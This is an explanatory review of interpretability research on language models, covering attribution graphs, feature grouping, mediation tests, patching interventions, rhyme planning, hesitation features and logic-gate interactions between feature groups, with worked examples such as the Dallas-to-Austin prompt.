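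Grouping features that are repeatedly active together doesn't require interpreting them first, and researchers have used this method to find modules for countries and for relations. But it can group features with different roles. For example, features for "capital" and "state" would be active together on every question in a set about state capitals. It can also miss features that share a role, such as the "during" features, each of which is active on only some of the prompts. Activation strength is no better a guide. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, found a correlation of only 0.02 between a feature's activation and its influence on the output in Gemma 2 2B.

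### The edge between two groups

Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a group to promote each other and to push downstream nodes in the same direction, whatever the members have in common. Only members in different layers can promote each other, because features in the same layer have no edges between them. When the members push in the same direction, a single arrow can represent the group. If one member raises a downstream feature by 2 and another lowers it by 2, the group has no overall effect on that feature, and one arrow can't show that both members matter.

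The formula that Ameisen and colleagues use for the edge from a source group $G$ to a target group $H$ can be written in two parts. The first is the share of each target member's input that comes from the source group:

$$r_j = \sum_{i \in G} a_{ij}$$

Here $i$ is a member of the source group, $j$ is a member of the target group, and $a_{ij}$ is the edge from $i$ to $j$ as a fraction of all the input that $j$ receives. The edge between the groups is a weighted average of these shares:

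$$E_{G\to H} = \frac{\sum_{j \in H} w_j\, r_j}{\sum_{j \in H} w_j}$$

The weight $w_j$ is the fraction of $j$'s input that comes from outside its group, so members that depend mainly on the rest of their group get less weight.

Suppose a "say Austin" group has two features. One gets 40 per cent of its input from the Texas group and nothing from its own group, so its weight is 1. The other gets 10 per cent from the Texas group and 70 per cent from the first "say Austin" feature, so its weight is 0.3. The edge is

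$$\frac{1 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.1}{1 + 0.3} \approx 0.33$$

An ordinary average would give 0.25. The weighting limits how much a feature that mostly repeats another member can dilute the connection.

The size of an edge depends partly on how researchers group the features, because the formula adds up the contributions of the source group's features but averages over the target group's features. The edge from the Texas group to the "say Austin" group would get stronger if researchers added another feature that contributes to "say Austin" to the Texas group. It would usually get weaker if they added a feature with little Texas input to the "say Austin" group.

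### A new step, or the same concept carried forward

Group boundaries are hardest to draw when similar features follow one another through the layers. Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, they found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. With a cross-layer transcoder, the whole path collapsed into features in layer 1.

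It makes sense to count such a path as one step because all its features carry the same piece of information. In many models, the values in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, so whatever an early layer wrote shrinks after normalisation. The model has to keep amplifying "Copenhagen" to keep it available, and this produces a chain of features.

Collapsing these chains makes graphs easier to read by shortening their paths. For an analogy about capital cities, paths from the prompt to the output had an average length of 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Collapsing the chains also reduces the risk that one missing feature stops researchers from tracing a chain further back.

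In the Copenhagen path, though, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, which started a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The CLT graph does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the interaction also happens in the original model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful on this point.

Grouping features by hand can hide the same exchange. If researchers put all the Copenhagen features into one group and all the Denmark features into another, the edges between the groups run in both directions. Neither group is upstream of the other, even though every edge between individual features runs from an earlier layer to a later one. To keep the order, the researchers would have to separate the early Copenhagen features from the later ones that the Denmark features helped activate. More generally, it makes sense to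 count later features as a new step when they receive information that the earlier ones lacked, or when they affect different things downstream.

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, developed a way to follow features from one layer to the next. They trained the features at each layer to predict which features would be active at the next layer, and how strongly. Training began at the last layer, whose features had to reproduce the model's output probabilities, and worked backwards. Kaneko and colleagues then calculated the virtual weights between each feature and all the features in the next layer. A feature has a clear successor if a large share of its total connection strength goes to one feature in the next layer.

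In GPT-2 Large, a feature for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" kept a fairly clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. Its strongest connection made up 0.31, 0.29 and 0.27 of the total connection strength at the three steps. A feature for speech split into one for what someone said and one for attributing it to a speaker, with shares of 0.22 and 0.18. Elsewhere, attribution features merged into a shared successor. A feature for local syntax gradually lost its successor, as the share of its strongest connection fell from 0.17 to 0.07.

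A persistent feature is a good candidate for a single group across layers, while a split or a merger looks more like a new step. The difference is one of degree, because even the feature for positive evaluations had about 70 per cent of its connection strength spread over other features. A feature and its strongest successor also don't always seem to represent the same concept. Kaneko and colleagues had one language model describe 50 features and their strongest successors, and another judged that the two descriptions referred to the same concept in 72 per cent of the pairs, compared with 48 per cent for SAEs trained to preserve the model's output and 2 per cent for random pairs.

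This continuity comes partly from training, which rewards features for predicting their successors, and partly from the residual stream, which changes slowly. Across eight models, carrying the stream forward unchanged accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in the next layer's feature scores, against 59 per cent for the trained features. Kaneko and colleagues have not yet traced the causal effects of a single concept through every layer.

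### Grouping by hand and by algorithm

Researchers can group features in many defensible ways, so one who expects a particular mechanism can choose groups that make it appear. Ameisen and colleagues call grouping "inherently somewhat subjective", and they chose which shared property defined a group according to the claim they were making. They did not measure how coherent their groups were and left readers to judge that.

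Interventions can expose some bad groups, as long as researchers fix the groups before they measure the effects. For example, if suppressing a supposed Texas group left the "say Austin" features unchanged, that would be evidence against the proposed connection. Ameisen and colleagues present their interventions as tests of groups already drawn from the graph, but they don't report a procedure that fixed the groups in advance. For each suppression in the acronym study, they also chose the range of layers with the largest effect on the output. Even a group fixed in advance can pass the test because of two or three important members while the rest contribute nothing.

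Algorithms leave less room for this kind of choice. Birardi's method, called probe prompting, starts from an attribution graph and asks a language model to propose relevant concepts. It then generates new prompts that keep the sentence structure but change the content, for instance by replacing Texas with California, and records where each feature is active. Fixed rules sort the features into three main types:

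- Semantic features respond to particular words or to a set of related words.
- Relationship features are active more diffusely, across phrases that link concepts.
- "Say X" features are active mostly on words such as "is" and "the", just before the model produces a particular word, and occur from layer 7 onwards.

The method names each group after the word it detects or promotes. It takes 10 to 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for an experienced person working by hand. It labelled one feature as related to Texas, while an existing automatic label was "AssemblyCulture". The texts that activated the feature included a Texas government document, which supported the new label. The original English version of the method failed on a French prompt.

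Birardi compared the groups with those from two simpler methods, using 39 features from a Michael Jordan prompt. Activation patterns within Birardi's groups had an average similarity of 0.762, against 0.130 for clustering by cosine similarity and 0.415 for grouping features in neighbouring layers. The comparison is partly circular, because Birardi's method forms its groups from activation patterns. The usual scores for how much of a graph a set of features explains couldn't distinguish the methods, since they depend on which features researchers keep and hardly at all on how they group them. Birardi left interventions for future work, so the groups are well-organised descriptions whose causal role is still untested.

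*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a simpler method, in which a language model groups the features using their descriptions. On questions like the one about Dallas, the method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. It could still wrongly group features that have similar descriptions but different downstream connections, like the three in the sapphire example.

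ADAG takes effects into account from the start. Arora and colleagues applied it to neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from Meta, though it can also work with transcoder features. For each neuron, they calculated how much of its activation came from each word of the prompt and how much it contributed to each likely next token. The similarity of neurons $i$ and $j$ is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|}\sum_{c \in C_{ij}} \frac{2\,p^{c}_{ij}\,q^{c}_{ij}}{p^{c}_{ij}+q^{c}_{ij}}$$

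$C_{ij}$ is the set of prompts on which both neurons appear in the circuit. On prompt $c$, $p^{c}_{ij}$ is the similarity of their inputs and $q^{c}_{ij}$ is the similarity of their effects on the output, with negative values set to zero. The fraction is a harmonic mean, which is high only when both numbers are high. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Neurons with opposite effects get a similarity of zero, even if their inputs are similar. A clustering algorithm then divides the neurons into groups.

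On questions about state capitals, with neurons divided into 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10 to 23 per cent of pairs under three standard clustering methods. The 64 groups were still not sharply separated, with a silhouette score of only 0.19. This score compares each neuron's similarity to its own group with its similarity to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1.

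Arora and colleagues formed these groups without using intervention results, then tested them by setting each group to zero. On the Dallas question, removing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Removing a group that promoted the first token of capital cities made "Texas" the most likely answer, at 93.4 per cent. Most of the other groups had little effect on the leading answers when removed on their own.

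Another prompt sometimes leads the model to tell a user to take several leftover pills at once. Removing a group of 13 neurons that are active on the word "pills" raised the share of responses with harmful advice from 28 to 88 per cent, which suggests that the group normally steers the model towards a safe answer. It also raised the share of incoherent responses from 5 to 21 per cent, so the removal disrupted more than safety. Doubling a group that responds to the word "ridiculous" raised harmful advice to 90 per cent, with 13 per cent of the responses incoherent.

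These results are better evidence for the groups than a match with a researcher's expectations would be. The grouping still depends partly on the researchers' choices, because Arora and colleagues set the number of groups by hand, 64 for the capitals and 20 for the pills.

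## Chains of influence through intermediate groups

Once researchers have grouped the features on a prompt, they can test whether one group influences another through a third. On the Dallas question, the Dallas features might activate Texas features, which then activate features that promote the word "Austin". Or the Dallas features might promote "Austin" directly, because the two city names often occur together in the training text. Suppressing the Dallas features would make "Austin" less likely in both cases, so researchers can't tell from that experiment alone which explanation is correct.

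An upstream group $U$ affects a downstream group $D$ through a middle group $M$ when three conditions hold:

- Changing $U$ changes $M$.
- Changing $M$ changes $D$.
- Changing $U$ has less effect on $D$, or none, if researchers hold $M$ at its original value.

Statisticians call this mediation. The last condition is needed because the other two can hold without it. For example, switching off $U$ might lower $M$ from 5 to 4, while $D$ responds only if $M$ falls below 2. Both links would then exist, but $U$ would not influence $D$ through $M$.

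Suppose that switching off the Dallas features lowers a "say Austin" feature from 10 to 4, a total effect of 6. The researchers switch off the Dallas features again, this time holding the Texas features at their original activation, and "say Austin" falls only to 9. Five of the six units ran through the Texas features, and one took some other route. (These numbers are invented.)

Another way to measure the same thing is to leave the Dallas features on and set the Texas features to the value they take when Dallas is off. If the effects add up, both methods give the same result. But the model might produce "Austin" as long as either group is active. In that case, holding Texas at its original value while Dallas is off would fully preserve the answer, which suggests that the whole effect runs through Texas. Switching off Texas alone would change nothing, which suggests that none of it does.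 When either route can replace the other, there is no single correct figure for how much each contributes.

The result also depends on which features the researchers put in the middle group. If they leave out some Texas features, those features can still change while the group is held fixed, and their contribution looks like an effect that bypasses Texas.

### Adding up routes of every length

An attribution graph can contain a huge number of routes between two features. Ameisen and colleagues add them up with what they call the indirect influence matrix. They take the absolute value of every edge, then scale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. This gives a table $A$ with a row for each target and a column for each source, where each entry is the share of the target's input that comes from that source.

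The strength of a path is the product of its edges in this table. Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the combined strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ gives the three-step paths, and so on. The indirect influence matrix is the sum:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum ends because edges only run forwards through the model, so no path exceeds a certain length. The expression on the right gives the same result without calculating each power.

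An example graph has three nodes, in the order Dallas, Texas and "say Austin". Texas gets 60 per cent of its input from Dallas. "Say Austin" gets 50 per cent from Texas and 10 per cent directly from Dallas. The remaining input comes from nodes left out of the example.

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0.6&0&0\\0.1&0.5&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0.3&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom-left entry of $A$ is the strength of the direct path from Dallas to "say Austin", which is 0.1. The same entry of $A^2$ is the strength of the path through Texas, which is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. There are no three-step paths, so the total influence of Dallas on "say Austin" is 0.4, and three-quarters of it runs through Texas.

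This figure gives the size of an influence but not its direction. If the direct edge were negative, it would cancel some of the influence that comes through Texas, but the matrix would still add 0.1 to the total. Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative edges to zero, but that leaves out suppression. The matrix also doesn't account for the features' thresholds. Because it is computed from the graph alone, it only predicts what an intervention in the original model should do, and researchers have to run the intervention to test that prediction.

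### The Dallas graph

In the best-known example of such a chain, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They sorted the relevant features into six groups by hand.

Three of the groups respond to the words "Dallas", "state" and "capital" in the prompt. The "capital" group contains four features that are most active on that exact word, along with more general ones. One of these is also active on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province, and another on words for "capital" in several languages. The features in the Texas group respond to various contexts related to the state, and none is specific to Dallas or Austin. A "say a capital" group promotes the names of capital cities, and a "say Austin" group promotes "Austin".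 One member of the "say Austin" group is active on text about landmarks in central Texas, but Lindsey and colleagues classified it by the word it promotes.

In the graph, the Dallas features and, to a lesser extent, the "state" features activate the Texas features. The "capital" features activate the "say a capital" group. The Texas and "say a capital" groups then promote the output "Austin", both directly and by activating the "say Austin" group.

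The graph also has a direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues call it a shortcut, and conclude that two-step and shortcut reasoning coexist on this prompt. The shortcut may be a memorised association between the two cities. But one cross-layer feature can write to many layers, and in the Copenhagen example this made an entire interaction between Copenhagen and Denmark features disappear from the graph. The Dallas features could likewise have absorbed part of a step through Texas, and the graph would then show that part as a direct edge.

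Biologists who study gene regulation use the term "feedforward loop" for this arrangement, in which one unit affects another both directly and through an intermediate. The loop is coherent if both routes push in the same direction. Lindsey and colleagues found the pattern in their graphs often enough to borrow the term. A forum post reports that 99 attribution graphs from Neuronpedia all contained more of these loops than random graphs did, even when the random graphs had the same number of connections at each node and ran in the same forward direction. On average, the count was 25.7 standard deviations above the random level. The analysis measured the shape of the graphs but involved no interventions on the models. The post also needs independent checking, since the forum's automated filter rejected it under a rule against AI-written text.

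### How researchers change a group

Researchers test a chain by changing an upstream group in the original model and measuring the effects downstream. This is harder with cross-layer features because each one writes to several layers, and adding its output at all of them can count the same effect twice.

A feature might add one unit to the output of the MLP in layer 2 and another to that of the MLP in layer 3. In the original model, the layer 3 MLP may have produced its unit only because it received the one from layer 2. If researchers add a unit at layer 2, the layer 3 MLP responds by producing an extra unit. They then add another at layer 3, which ends up with two units instead of one. Over many layers, the excess can become large.

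Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching to keep a change in one layer from inflating the change in the next. They choose a range of layers and calculate in advance what each MLP in the range would output with the feature changed. They then hold the MLPs at those outputs, instead of adding to whatever the model computes, and let the model run normally from the end of the range.

Holding MLP outputs fixed over a range of layers prevents features within that range from passing on their full effects. If researchers change a feature in layer 1 and hold the outputs fixed up to layer 5, a feature in layer 3 may still respond, but the fixed values at layers 4 and 5 overwrite much or all of what it would have passed on. A longer range includes more of what the changed feature writes but leaves fewer layers in which to observe the effects. If the range covered the whole model, every MLP output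 would be fixed in advance and the experiment would test nothing.

The acronym prompt from the previous section shows the trade-off. The features for "Analytics" mostly promote "DAG" through groups in layer 13 and later, such as one that promotes "DA". Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing an Analytics feature to level off as they extended the range of layers towards layer 13, and to shrink once it included those groups.

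Iterative patching recalculates the features within the range after each change, so they can respond to it. This captures effects that constrained patching misses. However, the method repeatedly translates between the model's activity and the transcoder's features, and each translation introduces errors that carry over to the next. The change also spreads to many more features, which makes iterative patching a less precise test of any one connection.

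### Why the next link along is the real test

Under constrained patching, the first link in a chain is almost certain to appear correct. If researchers freeze attention during the intervention, as they did when they built the graph, the intervention changes the target through the same fixed weights they used to calculate the edge. If the patching range also ends at the layer where the target takes its input, the result must match the graph's prediction.

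Suppose a graph shows $U$ activating $M$, $M$ activating $D$, and $D$ promoting a word. If researchers suppress $U$ and $M$ falls, that is weak evidence for the graph. The effects on $D$ and the word are more informative because they depend on how the original model responds to the change in $M$. Lindsey and colleagues note that these later effects might not appear if mechanisms missing from the graph outweigh them, or if the original model lacks the multi-step connection. They regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence because these changes are easy to interpret and the patching procedure does not guarantee them.

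The strength of the intervention also matters. Ameisen and colleagues often found that setting a group to zero did not meaningfully change the model's answer, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original activation. For example, multiplying an activation of 4 by −2 gives −8, a change of 12, which is three times the change from setting it to zero.

Interventions on a group of features may need to be strong because they capture only part of the mechanism, even when the graph describes it correctly. Constrained patching leaves out what a feature writes after the patched range of layers, and the error terms may carry some of the same information as the features. Groups also differ in size. In the acronym study, the group that promotes A as the next letter had one feature, while the group for D had six. Setting the A group to −1 times its original value had only a minor effect on the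 answer, but setting it to −5 times had a larger one.

Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of intervention strengths as somewhat ad hoc. Ablating a group of features shows what the model does without it, whereas setting the group to a large negative value counteracts whatever it normally supports. This can reveal what the group influences, but it exaggerates how much the model depends on the group.

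### Suppressing each group in turn

In the Dallas study, Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring any interventions, which made it harder to fit the groups to the results. They then set five of the six groups, one at a time, to −2 times their original activation. Percentages in the middle column are relative to a group's original activation, and those in the last column are probabilities.

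| Suppressed group | Other groups | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | "Austin", 98% |
| Dallas | Texas and "say Austin" fell to 0%; "say a capital" changed little | "Albany", 34%; "Sacramento", 33% |
| Capital | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" fell; Texas changed much less | "Texas", 66% |
| Say a capital | "Say Austin" fell to 18% | "Texas", 76% |
| Texas | "Say Austin" fell to 21% | No clear favourite; "Austin", 6% |
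| State | Smaller reductions | "Austin", 91% |

Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name the capital of a different state, while suppressing the "capital" features made it name Texas instead of its capital. As expected from the graph, each suppression removed one part of the question and left the other largely intact.

The Texas row is the most informative about mediation. Lindsey and colleagues left the Dallas features active, so the shortcut was still available, yet "Austin" fell from 98 to 6 per cent. This is good evidence that the Texas features lie on the route to the answer, but it doesn't show that the shortcut is weak. Texas features at −2 times their normal level suppress "Austin" and could cancel out a shortcut that would normally be quite strong.

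### Swapping Texas for California

A stricter test replaces the middle group with a different one and checks whether the answer changes to match. Lindsey and colleagues took a set of California features from the same question about Oakland, whose graph had the same structure, with California in place of Texas and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features at twice their normal strength. The model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97 per cent.

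Suppressing features can make an answer less likely simply by damaging the model's computation, but damage is a poor explanation for a confident, specific and correct answer to a different question. The later features evidently take the state from the middle group and combine it with the request for a capital, even though the prompt still mentions Dallas.

Other swaps also worked. Georgia features produced "Atlanta" (78 per cent) at twice their normal strength. Three other groups needed eight times their normal strength: British Columbia features produced "Victoria" (92 per cent), China features "Beijing" (66 per cent), and Byzantine Empire features "Constantinople" (93 per cent). Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for places other than US states may fit less naturally into the mechanism active on this prompt.

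The swap tests the link from the middle group to the answer. The evidence for the link from Dallas to Texas comes from the earlier experiment, in which Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features. The Texas features fell to zero, but constrained patching can produce that kind of result almost automatically. The answer also changed to other state capitals, which is better evidence that Dallas normally supplies the information about the state.

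Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, describes similar experiments on Neuronpedia with the open model Gemma 2 2B. Suppressing the capital group made the model answer "Texas". Suppressing the Texas group made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York, and adding a California feature that was not in the original graph made it answer "Sacramento". This agrees with Hanna and colleagues' swap in the same model. Suppressing Texas left no clear answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whereas Gemma gave another state's capital. The two models seem to share the middle step but respond differently when it is missing. Lin calls the results fairly strong evidence for the proposed chain, though not proof.

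### How often the graphs are right

Researchers tend to publish the cases that work, so individual cases can't show how reliable the graphs are in general. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In the broadest check, an ablation experiment, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects predicted from matrix $B$ and the measured effects. In the examples they published, few pairs of features had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse. This suggests that other parts of the model seldom cancel the effects that the graph predicts.

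The figure needs some caution because some of the agreement comes from easy cases. Each ablation covered the feature's own layer and the next two, and direct effects within that range are nearly certain to match. The match between the graph's underlying model and the original model gets worse over longer stretches of layers. The comparison also used absolute values, so a pair could count as agreement even if the graph showed the first feature activating the second and the ablation showed the first suppressing the second.

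In a related test, Ameisen and colleagues measured how much ablating each feature changed the model's output probabilities. A feature's influence through all routes predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both were better predictors than its activation. A feature's importance therefore depends partly on its effects through other features.

A feature can influence the output mainly through later features, as a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows. In an academic reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model correctly predicted 1995 as the year of publication. One active feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The volume number ends in 6, and the year before the journal began, 1959, ends in 9, so their sum ends in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed this feature, the direct effect on the output was weak, but the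 suppression also weakened later features that represent the sum and promote the digit, which was enough to change the prediction. The feature's direct edge to the output therefore greatly understates its influence. Replacing the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

### A chain across a line of verse

On the Dallas prompt, all the steps happen before the model produces its first word. In rhyming verse, a chain can start at the end of one line and affect a word at the end of the next.

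Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, waiting until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

An important part of the graph for "rabbit" was active at the line break, before the second line began. Features active on "it" activated features for words that rhyme with it, which in turn activated features for possible final words, including "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features from the line break contributed to other features that promote the word "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues call this planning. The "rabbit" features at the line break seem to be ordinary ones that are also active when the word appears in a text.

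They tested the chain by changing features at the line break while keeping the words "His hunger was like a starving" in place:

- Suppressing "rabbit" made "habit" the final word in 95 per cent of cases, up from 19 per cent.
- Suppressing the rhyme features reduced both planned-word groups to less than a tenth of their original activation. The model now favoured "jaguar" (35 per cent) and "cobra" (21 per cent).
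- Suppressing the rhyme features and activating features for an "ee" sound gave "chimpanzee" in 42 per cent of cases.

The suppression seems to have removed the rhyme but kept the meaning of the line, since "jaguar" and "cobra" don't rhyme with "it" but both name animals that can be hungry. These interventions used −10 times the original activation, far stronger than those in the Dallas study.

A planned word could influence the last word of the line through the text in between, because once the model has written "like a starving", an animal is an obvious continuation. Keeping the middle of the line fixed rules out this path, so any remaining effect must pass through the model's internal activity. The features at the line break still had a large effect, so the planned word also influences the last word through that internal activity.

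The planned word also shapes the words that lead up to it. The "rabbit" features promoted a group of features active before comparisons such as "like a", and suppressing "rabbit" changed the second line to "His hunger was a powerful habit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for both planned words, activated those for "green" and let the model rewrite the whole second line, the line ended in "green" in 73 per cent of 500 attempts. The same change at other positions did not affect the final word.

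In a random sample of 25 poems, researchers activated features for either "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. The added features could override the rhyme scheme. In one poem, for example, the first line ended in "light" and the next ended in "verdant green".

Researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the planned words. The interventions show what these features do when they can be found, but not how often the model plans words ahead.

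### Planning "an accountant"

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* sets a stricter standard for planning. A model must represent a word in advance, and that representation must cause the model both to produce the word later (forward planning) and to produce a context that suits it (backward planning). Predicting a later word from the model's activity is not enough to show planning. Given "The capital of Texas", for example, a model might already represent "Austin", but it doesn't need that representation to produce the next word, "is".

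The study tested five open models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an". "An" is right only because the next word is "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest models always chose "a".

The graphs contained features for the planned word, such as "accountant". These activated features that promoted the correct article, "a" or "an". Setting the planned-word features to zero made "an" less likely in cases that a model had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases that a model had got wrong, while multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. The effects on "a" cases were close to zero, perhaps because "a" is far more common in English and a model can choose it by default.

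A simpler explanation for these results could be that the "accountant" features promote "an" directly, without involving other features. To test this, the researchers changed the planned-word features again while holding the model's other features fixed, which applies the third condition for mediation to a real model. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the planned-word features now lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Much of the planned-word features' influence must therefore pass through other features, and the graphs point to the ones that promote "a" and "an". Because the test held all the other features fixed at once, it doesn't show how much of the effect passes through the "a" and "an" features.

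It is also possible that the model treats "an accountant" as a single expression, in which case choosing "an" would hardly count as planning. But the study found similar planning features when a model had to choose between "is" and "are" before a number, as in "there is 1 dog left", which a model is much less likely to treat as a single expression.

The medium-sized models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, had the beginnings of the same mechanism. They had far fewer planned-word features active when they wrongly chose "a" than when they correctly chose "an". The largest model had many active in both cases. Boosting these features improved the medium-sized models' results, so the later links in their chains seem to work when they receive enough input.

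The Qwen models' poetry results were weaker than Claude 3.5 Haiku's. Given 985 first lines, the larger Qwen models produced a rhyme more than half the time. The models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones did not shape the rest of the line around it. Claude may be more capable, or the difference may come partly from the tools, since the Qwen study used per-layer transcoders. When the researchers steered Qwen models towards a planned word in ordinary prose, however, they found both forward and backward planning. Both increased with model size, and forward planning developed faster.

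### Features that make a model hesitate

A chain can also pass through the text that a model writes. Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and they often interrupt it with words such as "wait". Each word becomes part of the input for what follows, so a feature that promotes "wait" at one point can influence thousands of later tokens.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, studied where this hesitation comes from. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. They kept the original MLPs and trained a small transcoder, called an adapter, beside each one to supply what the reasoning training had changed, so each adapter feature represents something that the training added or altered.

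An automatic classifier labelled only 8.6 per cent of the features as directly related to reasoning. Some of these promote hesitation words such as "wait", and others respond to stages of an argument, such as revisiting an assumption. Hu and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace the hesitation words to about 5,600 features, or 2.4 per cent of the total.

Removing these features from the adapters more than halved the length of responses without reducing accuracy on three of the four sets of test questions. On those three sets, much of the text after the hesitation words evidently did little to help the model answer correctly. Suppressing the same features in the reasoning model also shortened its responses, and accuracy fell slightly.

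## How a downstream group combines two upstream groups

Most groups receive input from several others at once, not from just one as in a chain. On the Dallas question, the "say Austin" features receive input from both the Texas features and the "say a capital" features. The attribution graph has an arrow from each, but the arrows look the same whether those features need both inputs, add them together, or would respond just as well to either one alone.

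### AND, OR and ADDER

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes these cases as logic gates. In an AND gate, the target responds only when all its inputs are active, so a downstream group that works this way is a conjunction. In an OR gate, any one active input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately and the contributions add up.

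A feature's threshold can determine whether it acts as an AND gate or an ADDER gate. In an invented example, two upstream features, A and B, each contribute 1.0 to a target feature's pre-activation. The table shows the target's activation in all four conditions, first with a threshold of 1.5 and then with 0.5.

| | Threshold 1.5, B off | Threshold 1.5, B on | Threshold 0.5, B off | Threshold 0.5, B on |
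|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| A on | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

With the higher threshold, the target is active only when A and B are both active. With the lower one, either input activates it, and the second input adds as much as the first. The interaction term expresses the difference as one number:

$$I = f(A,B) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\varnothing)$$

Here $f(A,B)$ is the activation with both inputs on, $f(A)$ and $f(B)$ are the activations with only one on, and $f(\varnothing)$ is the activation with neither. The last term corrects for background activation, which the two subtractions remove twice. For the threshold of 1.5, the interaction term is 2.0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2.0. For the threshold of 0.5, it is 2.0 − 1.0 − 1.0 + 0 = 0, so A has the same effect whether or not B is active.

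An OR gate has a negative interaction term. If the target reached 2.0 with A alone, B alone or both, the term would be 2.0 − 2.0 − 2.0 + 0 = −2.0. The invented feature can't level off like this, because its activation keeps growing with its input. But a researcher who recorded only whether it was active, not how strongly, would mistake it for an OR gate at the lower threshold.

### Why suppressing one input at a time is not enough

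When both inputs are active, A and B each contribute 1.0 to the target at either threshold, so each incoming edge carries half the input. At the lower threshold, setting A to zero halves the target's activation, which matches A's share of the input. At the higher threshold, the target needs both inputs, so setting either one to zero removes its whole activation of 2.0. The two effects add up to 4.0, twice the target's activation. For a conjunction, an edge therefore understates how much the target depends on each input.

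Stronger suppression makes it even harder to tell a conjunction from an additive target. When A is set to −1 times its original value, it contributes −1.0 and cancels B, so the invented additive target falls to zero at both thresholds, just as a conjunction would.

Suppressing upstream groups A and B one at a time, even to exactly zero, leaves out the condition where both are suppressed. Suppose a downstream group has an activation of 2.0 normally and 1.0 when only one of the two is set to zero. If its activation would fall to 0 with both set to zero, the inputs add up. If it would stay at 1.0, half of its normal activation doesn't depend on A or B, and the other half requires both together. The interaction term is 0 in the first case and 1.0 in the second, but the three measured activations are the same in both cases.

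Likewise, only suppressing both inputs of an OR gate can show that they matter, because each is a backup for the other.

Chen and colleagues get around this by combining two kinds of experiment. In one, they start from an ordinary run and replace one input with its value from a different prompt, which removes the information that input carried. In the other, they start from a run on the different prompt and restore one input to its original value.

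| Gate | Removing one input | Restoring one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Large effect | No effect |
| OR | No effect | Large effect |
| ADDER | Some effect | Some effect |

Connections that matter only in the removal experiment belong to AND gates, those that matter only in the restoring experiment belong to OR gates, and those that matter in both belong to ADDER gates. Comparing the two experiments takes far fewer runs than testing every combination of inputs. Most earlier circuit searches used only removal, so they tended to miss some or all of the inputs to OR gates.

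Chen and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The connections ran between whole attention heads and MLPs, not between features. To check the AND, OR and ADDER labels, they removed either one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the output changed. For AND gates, removing two connections changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had very little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two had a significantly larger effect than removing one.

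AND gates typically joined components with different functions, which makes sense if the target needs both kinds of information. The inputs to OR gates nearly always had the same function and seem to have been backups for one another. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output.

However, the labels depend partly on how many connections each search keeps. If the removal search keeps many more than the restoring search, some ADDER connections appear only in the removal list and are mislabeled AND. Chen and colleagues kept the two lists equal in size to limit this. The proportions of the three kinds also depended on the search method. They were roughly equal with one method, but another produced far more ADDER connections, so it is still unclear how common conjunctions are, even in this small model.

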